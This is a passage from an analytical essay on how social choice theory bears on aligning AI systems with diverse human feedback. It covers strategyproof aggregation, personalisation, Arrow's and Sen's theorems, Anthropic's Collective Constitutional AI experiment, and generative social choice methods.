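| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss was larger where majorities were narrower on average. In theory, the loss has no upper limit, because a small group may care intensely about something that everyone else slightly opposes. The trolley figure deserves the most caution, because random guessing would have predicted half the choices. The food data came from only 19 people.

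These calculations assume that developers already know what each person reports. In practice, they have to infer it from a limited number of noisy comparisons, which annotators can also falsify. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed an approximately strategyproof method for this stage. It estimates each annotator's preferences and uses the median, as the council in the parks example could do to stop Ben from exaggerating. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a trade-off between giving annotators a reason to be honest and training the best possible model.

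Kim and colleagues allow some manipulation but limit what a group can gain from it. No matter how its members misreport, a group that makes up a share $w$ of the annotators can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above $\gamma_1w+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$. If $\gamma_1$ is 0.8, a tenth of the annotators could raise that probability to at most 28 percent. RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit.

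### Personalisation

Many disagreements don't need a collective decision. If one user likes short replies and another likes long ones, a chatbot can give each what they want.

Training a separate model for every user would take far more data than most people provide. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that treat each person's reward function as a mixture of a few common ones, such as one for brevity and one for warmth. Developers estimate a user's mixture from a handful of that user's choices and adapt a shared model to fit it.

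With personalisation, the assistant in the Pell Grant example could mention the grant to students who need it without boring the others. But it would first have to work out who needs it. A student who has never heard of the grant won't ask about it, and past choices between answers may be weak evidence of family income. Halpern and colleagues also note the concern that personalised answers may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing beliefs, which has led to calls for limits on personalisation.

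When a decision affects several people, giving each user their own answer doesn't resolve the conflict. Two people may want different rules for allocating kidneys, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients can follow only one of them. A chatbot that helps a user write abusive messages may suit that user, but the person who receives them has no say in how it behaves. Somebody therefore has to decide which choices belong to the user alone, as in the case of Lewd and Prude. Some people would consider a chatbot that always supports its user's politics a private convenience, while others would worry about its effect on elections.

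## Institutions for deciding which values an AI system follows

Whichever training method a company uses, someone has to decide whose feedback to collect, what to ask, and which questions to leave to each user. Researchers disagree about who should make these decisions, and a few have run experiments in which members of the public helped make them.

### Choices that come before any vote

Many writers on AI ethics want AI systems to follow the values of society as a whole, so that designers don't impose their own. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that society has no single set of values for a system to follow. What the system learns depends on how its designers answer three questions:

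- Standing: whose values count?
- Measurement: how does the system find out what those people value?
- Aggregation: how does it combine their values?

Social choice theorists have mostly studied how to aggregate people's values. Baum uses a self-driving car to illustrate the other two questions, whose values count and how to measure them. If the car learns how fast to drive from its passengers' habits, only the passengers' values count, although the car's pollution affects everybody else. He cites a finding that a self-driving car's energy efficiency can vary by 13 percent depending on how designers program it.

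Even one person's values can look different depending on how they are measured. An environmentalist who drives fast appears to hold different values when judged by her driving than when she fills in a questionnaire. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, which found rates from −6 percent to infinity. At −6 percent, the future matters more than the present, and at infinity it doesn't matter at all. Some of the variation arose because researchers asked about different things, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from their methods of measurement.

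Some authors would have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best-known version is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. For example, the philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, a view that few people start with and that implies humanity should die out. Designers would also have to decide how long the imagined reflection should last and whether people should do it alone or in groups.

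Baum argues that designers can't leave these questions to the AI, because any process for answering them must already include some people and exclude others. American women, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. He concludes that letting society decide doesn't free designers from making ethical choices, and that this strengthens the case for building in an ethical theory from the start.

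Baum is right that designers can't avoid the choices, but his conclusion about building in a theory is less convincing. A designer who gives every adult an equal say has made an ethical decision, but usually can't tell what the adults will want, while a designer who writes the answers knows what they will be. Baum's argument is stronger for those who can't speak for themselves, such as animals and future generations, since somebody has to decide whether they count and then guess what they would want. If AI systems also counted, anyone able to copy the software could make enough of them to outvote humanity.

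### Changing society's values first

Someone who wants to influence an AI system that follows society's values can also try to change those values before the system measures them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts the possibilities by his three questions:

| | While designing the system | Once people are using it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
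| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | |

On this view, strategic voting, which theorists have studied for decades, is only one kind of manipulation, and the most extreme kind is killing. Suppose one country invests in weapons while another builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive. The first country can then take control of the system by killing the second country's population.

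Designers could weaken this incentive by counting the values that people recorded before a fixed date, including those of people who have since died. But the system would then keep following opinions that living people had given up. A fixed date also wouldn't correct for the effects of past violence. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if it weren't for genocide, so their values would carry more weight.

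A milder kind of manipulation has already happened. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they quickly taught it to be obscene.

Baum defines manipulation so broadly that it includes teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage, both of which he regards as good. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and he argues that this standard can't come from society's values, because the choice of standard affects what those values turn out to be. Democracies face the same difficulty, yet they ban bribing and threatening voters and allow persuasion without agreeing on a complete theory of which influence is good. A company that consults the public could likewise stop one group from submitting thousands of fake responses.

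### Whether Arrow's theorem rules out alignment with everybody

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) argues that democratic feedback can't align one AI with everyone, even if the annotators represent its users perfectly. He applies Arrow's theorem to annotators who rank a model's possible answers, and concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating all annotators equally.

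Arrow's theorem doesn't quite show this. The Borda count and Copeland's method both treat annotators equally, and they fail the theorem's conditions for other reasons. What does follow is that developers can defend several rules, which may give different results. Mishra's own example has three answers:

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 45% | 2, 3, 1 |
| 25% | 3, 1, 2 |

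Answer 2 wins under plurality voting. If answer 3 is eliminated and its supporters' votes pass to their second choice, answer 1 wins by 55 percent to 45. Mishra reverses the two winners. Two companies could therefore collect identical feedback but train models that behave differently because they use different voting rules. Mishra recommends that companies publish their voting rules, which is good advice even if his larger argument fails.

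The larger argument needs several premises. The first is Arrow's requirement that the rule work for every possible set of rankings, which is reasonable for a company that can't predict what people will disagree about. But because of this requirement, the theorem shows only that some possible disagreements would cause problems, not that people's actual disagreements do.

Mishra also treats independence of irrelevant alternatives as a condition any reasonable rule must satisfy. But a rule can violate it and still give everyone an equal vote, so it is hard to see why violating it makes a rule undemocratic. He also assumes that annotators report only rankings. Developers can use other rules if they can estimate how much each answer matters to people and are willing to compare those amounts between people.

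Finally, the argument assumes that everybody must get the same answer, but personalisation can remove many disputes about tone, length and taste.

The second part of Mishra's case uses Sen's liberal paradox, the conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences. He imagines two annotators judging three statements: that a political party is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra says that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this leads to a contradiction.

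Mishra's example doesn't produce Sen's paradox, because the ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies every requirement he lists. A and B agree only that 3 is better than 1, which this ranking respects. Mishra also lets B decide both comparisons, whereas Sen's theorem requires two people with rights. The paradox would appear if A decided between 1 and 3, B decided between 2 and 3, and B's ranking were 1, 2, 3. But B would then most want the model to call the party fascist, which makes no sense for someone who wants to deny that it is.

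Sen's theorem doesn't support Mishra's claim that any AI trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some way. According to the theorem, rights and unanimity conflict for some combinations of preferences, but not all. One of Mishra's examples is a student who doesn't want to see racist language in the classroom. A setting on that student's account could meet this request without a collective decision, though the theorem could still apply to other cases.

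Mishra recommends building models for narrower groups instead of one model for everybody. This helps if the members of a group want similar things. Making the group smaller isn't enough, because Arrow's theorem applies even to two people choosing among three answers.

Developers could also settle for partial agreement. In the student essay *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Reddy reports that the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit argue that an AI can follow the preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding deaths and harmful discrimination. Where society disagrees, they argue, it should respect fundamental rights. This seems a sensible starting point, though people who agree that discrimination is wrong often disagree about what counts as discrimination.

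### Using social choice to design the process

In December 2023, researchers from computer science, philosophy and mathematics met in Berkeley to discuss what social choice theory could offer AI developers. The resulting paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), presents the theorems as a reason to choose rules carefully. Conitzer and colleagues want developers, who already combine people's judgments, to do so deliberately, using what theorists know about each method. They expect this to make systems fairer, improve answers to factual questions and win wider public support.

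Conitzer and colleagues devote much of their paper to decisions that come before aggregation. Developers have to define the options, which could be single answers, written principles or probabilities of giving various answers. They also need a form of feedback that is natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Comments in a text box meet the first two requirements, but in 2024 developers couldn't easily train on them. Sorting answers alphabetically would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about people's values. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose how to give feedback, though the developer would then have to decide how much weight to give a written comment relative to a ranking.

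Researchers also ask who gives the feedback used to train AI systems. Mishra reports that about half the people whose judgments OpenAI used came from the Philippines or Bangladesh, probably because labour there was cheap, and that OpenAI selected people who agreed with its researchers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing these people with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting people vote for representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust.

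A sample can stand in for a whole population if it is random and large enough. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models each piece of feedback as one random person's view on one random question. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and developers pick the model that agrees with the most feedback. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average public support is within $2\epsilon$ of the best any available model could achieve, provided the number of judgments is at least

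$$\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $V$ measures how many different patterns of answers the available models can produce. Halving the permitted error therefore takes roughly four times as many judgments. But the guarantee concerns average support, so a minority could lose on every question. The guarantee fails if the annotators aren't a random sample of the people who matter. When questions have three or more answers, Qiu proves impossibility results similar to Arrow's.

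Conitzer and colleagues don't say which rule developers should use, though the choice can change the result. In one of their examples, with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and a Condorcet method called ranked pairs each elect a different option. Developers can use social choice theory to work out what each rule would do, but they would still have to defend the one they chose.

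### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to adding up preferences at all. People's preferences change, depend on context and often rest on reasons that a ranking leaves out. A person may also hold values that they can't weigh against each other on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

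Suppose a housing charity offers a chatbot that advises on rental disputes. Landlords and tenants would each like it to favour their own side. If the charity followed the preferences of the larger group, the chatbot would side with tenants. But both groups might agree that it should describe the law accurately and tell people when they have a weak case. That agreement is about what an adviser should do, rather than what each person would like to hear. An annotator who chooses between two answers may be picking the one an adviser should give or the one they would like to hear, and the data don't show which.

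This approach suits a world with many AI systems, because a tutor, a medical adviser and a debating partner need different standards. It doesn't specify what happens when negotiation fails. If everyone has to consent, any participant can block a change, and the result depends on the rules in force at the start. If a majority is enough, the participants are still voting, but on norms instead of answers. Conitzer and colleagues already include written principles among the things people might vote on, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

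People may care about the procedure as well as the result. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, point out that the usual models record preferences over outcomes and can't represent a demand such as "use a rule that everybody can check". Someone might accept a chatbot's policy on political questions if it came from a fair public process, but reject the same policy if a company imposed it. Abramowitz and Mattei's framework lets people state such demands formally, but developers would still have to decide what to do when the demands conflict.

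### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organisation, tested having members of the public write the principles used to train a language model. They used *constitutional AI*, a training method in which a model compares answers according to written principles and its judgments replace some of the human feedback. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public wrote the principles and how the resulting model behaved.

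The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement.

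Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For instance, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was a reasonable technical decision, but a model that can send messages could report a crime, and the public might want to decide whether it should.

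Polis sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the estimated levels of agreement in each group $g$:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}\Pr(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and everyone in the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Then 90 percent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.70. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so the second statement would pass and the first would fail, although more people agree with the first.

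This gives a minority some protection against the majority, but only if the software identifies it as a group. A small minority spread across both groups would barely affect the scores. The cut-off was also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers kept 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in the company's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, on clear answers and on adapting to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

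| Test | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The company's constitution therefore had a small advantage on harmlessness, and the other differences were negligible. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability.

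With public input, the model's answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality. But it was more willing to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

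Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, so the principles may not have caused all these differences. They also found less disagreement than one might expect, with a gap of about 75 percentage points between the shares who agreed and disagreed with the typical statement. But it is easier to agree that an AI should be honest, kind and respectful of free speech than to agree on what it should do when an honest answer is unkind.

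Participants voted on each principle separately and never ranked them, so the model had to resolve such conflicts itself. Part of the problem is how to combine values, since even one person who accepts all the principles has to weigh them against each other. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that researchers should distinguish combining values from combining different people's views. If participants also voted on difficult cases, developers would learn more about how people want a model to make trade-offs.

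### Statements drafted by a language model

Polis participants could vote only on statements that somebody had written. Language models make it possible to look for a statement that more people would support.

The *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements intended to express a group's common ground. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Michiel Bakker and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a language model to write one consensus statement from a group's written opinions and used reward models to predict how acceptable each member would find it. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, who presented the Habermas Machine in 2024, combined rankings of the draft statements with Schulze's method, which Debian also uses. The method suits the task because adding clones of one draft can't change the winner from one of the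 other drafts to another.

Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators. This is evidence that the system drafts well, but people may prefer a statement because it is well written or vague enough to offend nobody. A group that accepts the same sentence about immigration may still disagree about how many visas to issue.

Fish and colleagues look for several statements that together represent the range of opinion. Their method uses a language model to predict how well a statement would represent a given person, and to write a new statement that would represent a given number of people as well as possible. They prove what the method guarantees if the model does both tasks perfectly, then test how well a real model does them.

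Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20. The method looks for a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate highly, choosing the one whose lowest rating within its group is highest. It assigns the statement to those 20 people, sets them aside and repeats the process with the remaining 80.

The guarantee, called *balanced justified representation*, is that whenever 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least $\theta$, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at least $\theta$. It holds because all 20 are still available at the start of the first round in which the method assigns a statement to any of them. In that round, the method could therefore find a statement that 20 people rate at least $\theta$. It picks the best statement available, so everyone assigned a statement in that round, including at least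 one member of the group, rates it at least $\theta$.

This guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, whereas a guarantee for an ordinary election covers only the candidates on the ballot. But, as with equal shares in participatory budgeting, it ensures something for only one member of each group.

Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 Americans, used them to produce five statements and then surveyed another 100 people. They matched each statement to an equal number of the new participants, and 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented. The result is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it measures how well the statements describe people's opinions. A legislature would still have to decide which abortion law to pass, and a company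 would still have to decide which answer its chatbot should give.

A follow-up paper, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), allows statements to have different costs within a budget and examines what happens when the language model makes mistakes. It proves that if the model's predictions of people's ratings can be wrong by up to $\beta$, and the statements it writes can fall short of the best possible by up to $\delta$, no method can guarantee a group's representation to within less than $2\beta+\delta$. The factor of two arises because the model may rate the statement people get $\beta$ too high and a better one $\beta$ too low. If $\beta$ is half a point and $\delta$ a quarter of a point, the guarantee has to allow for a shortfall of at least 1.25 points.

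Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones because they consistently leave the same groups worse off. A model might, for example, interpret fluent writers more accurately than people who write little, or draft moderate statements more skilfully than radical ones. The company that trains the drafting model also gains some of the power that committees and chairs have when they write the options. One safeguard is to let participants rate the final statements themselves and submit alternatives.

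### Who has the final say

In its summary of the 2023 experiment *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that a small number of developers mainly set the values of AI systems, with little opportunity for the public to contribute. The constitution it then used for its Claude models drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry guidelines on user safety and principles from other organisations. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the company's decision that year to fund experiments in democratic ways of governing AI behaviour, and Fish and colleagues report that Meta ran experiments too.

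Consulting the public isn't the same as letting it decide, as the Anthropic experiment illustrates:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which population to consult | Researchers |
| What to propose | Participants, with 21 examples from the researchers |
| Which proposals to remove or reword | Researchers |
| Which proposals to support | Participants |
| How many ideas to keep | Researchers |
| How to turn them into training instructions | Researchers |
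| What to do when principles conflict | The trained model |

To limit their own influence, the researchers had several of them merge similar statements independently before agreeing on a version, and they published the votes and code so that others could check the results. But they were testing a research model, and the company could still decide which principles its products would follow.

A public body has much less freedom to drop a procedure when it dislikes the result. In the United States, a federal agency that wants to issue a binding regulation usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final decision. People harmed by the regulation can ask a court to overturn it. Legislators can change the law that gave the agency its powers, and voters can replace the legislators. These checks don't guarantee a good regulation, and organised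 interests often submit the most detailed comments.

A company could adopt some of these duties voluntarily. It could publish its rules for model behaviour before training on them, explain which public suggestions it rejected, and let people appeal against a rule to a panel it can't dismiss. Appeals would have to cover the rule as well as the individual answer, because correcting one answer doesn't change how the model responds to other people. The panel would also need the power to order a change, although retraining a model can be slow and expensive.

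It is less clear who should be able to appeal. An elected government answers to the people in its territory, but a chatbot may have users in a hundred countries with different laws and opinions. Dissatisfied users have some influence because they can switch to another company. People who don't use the chatbot but are harmed by its advice don't have that option.
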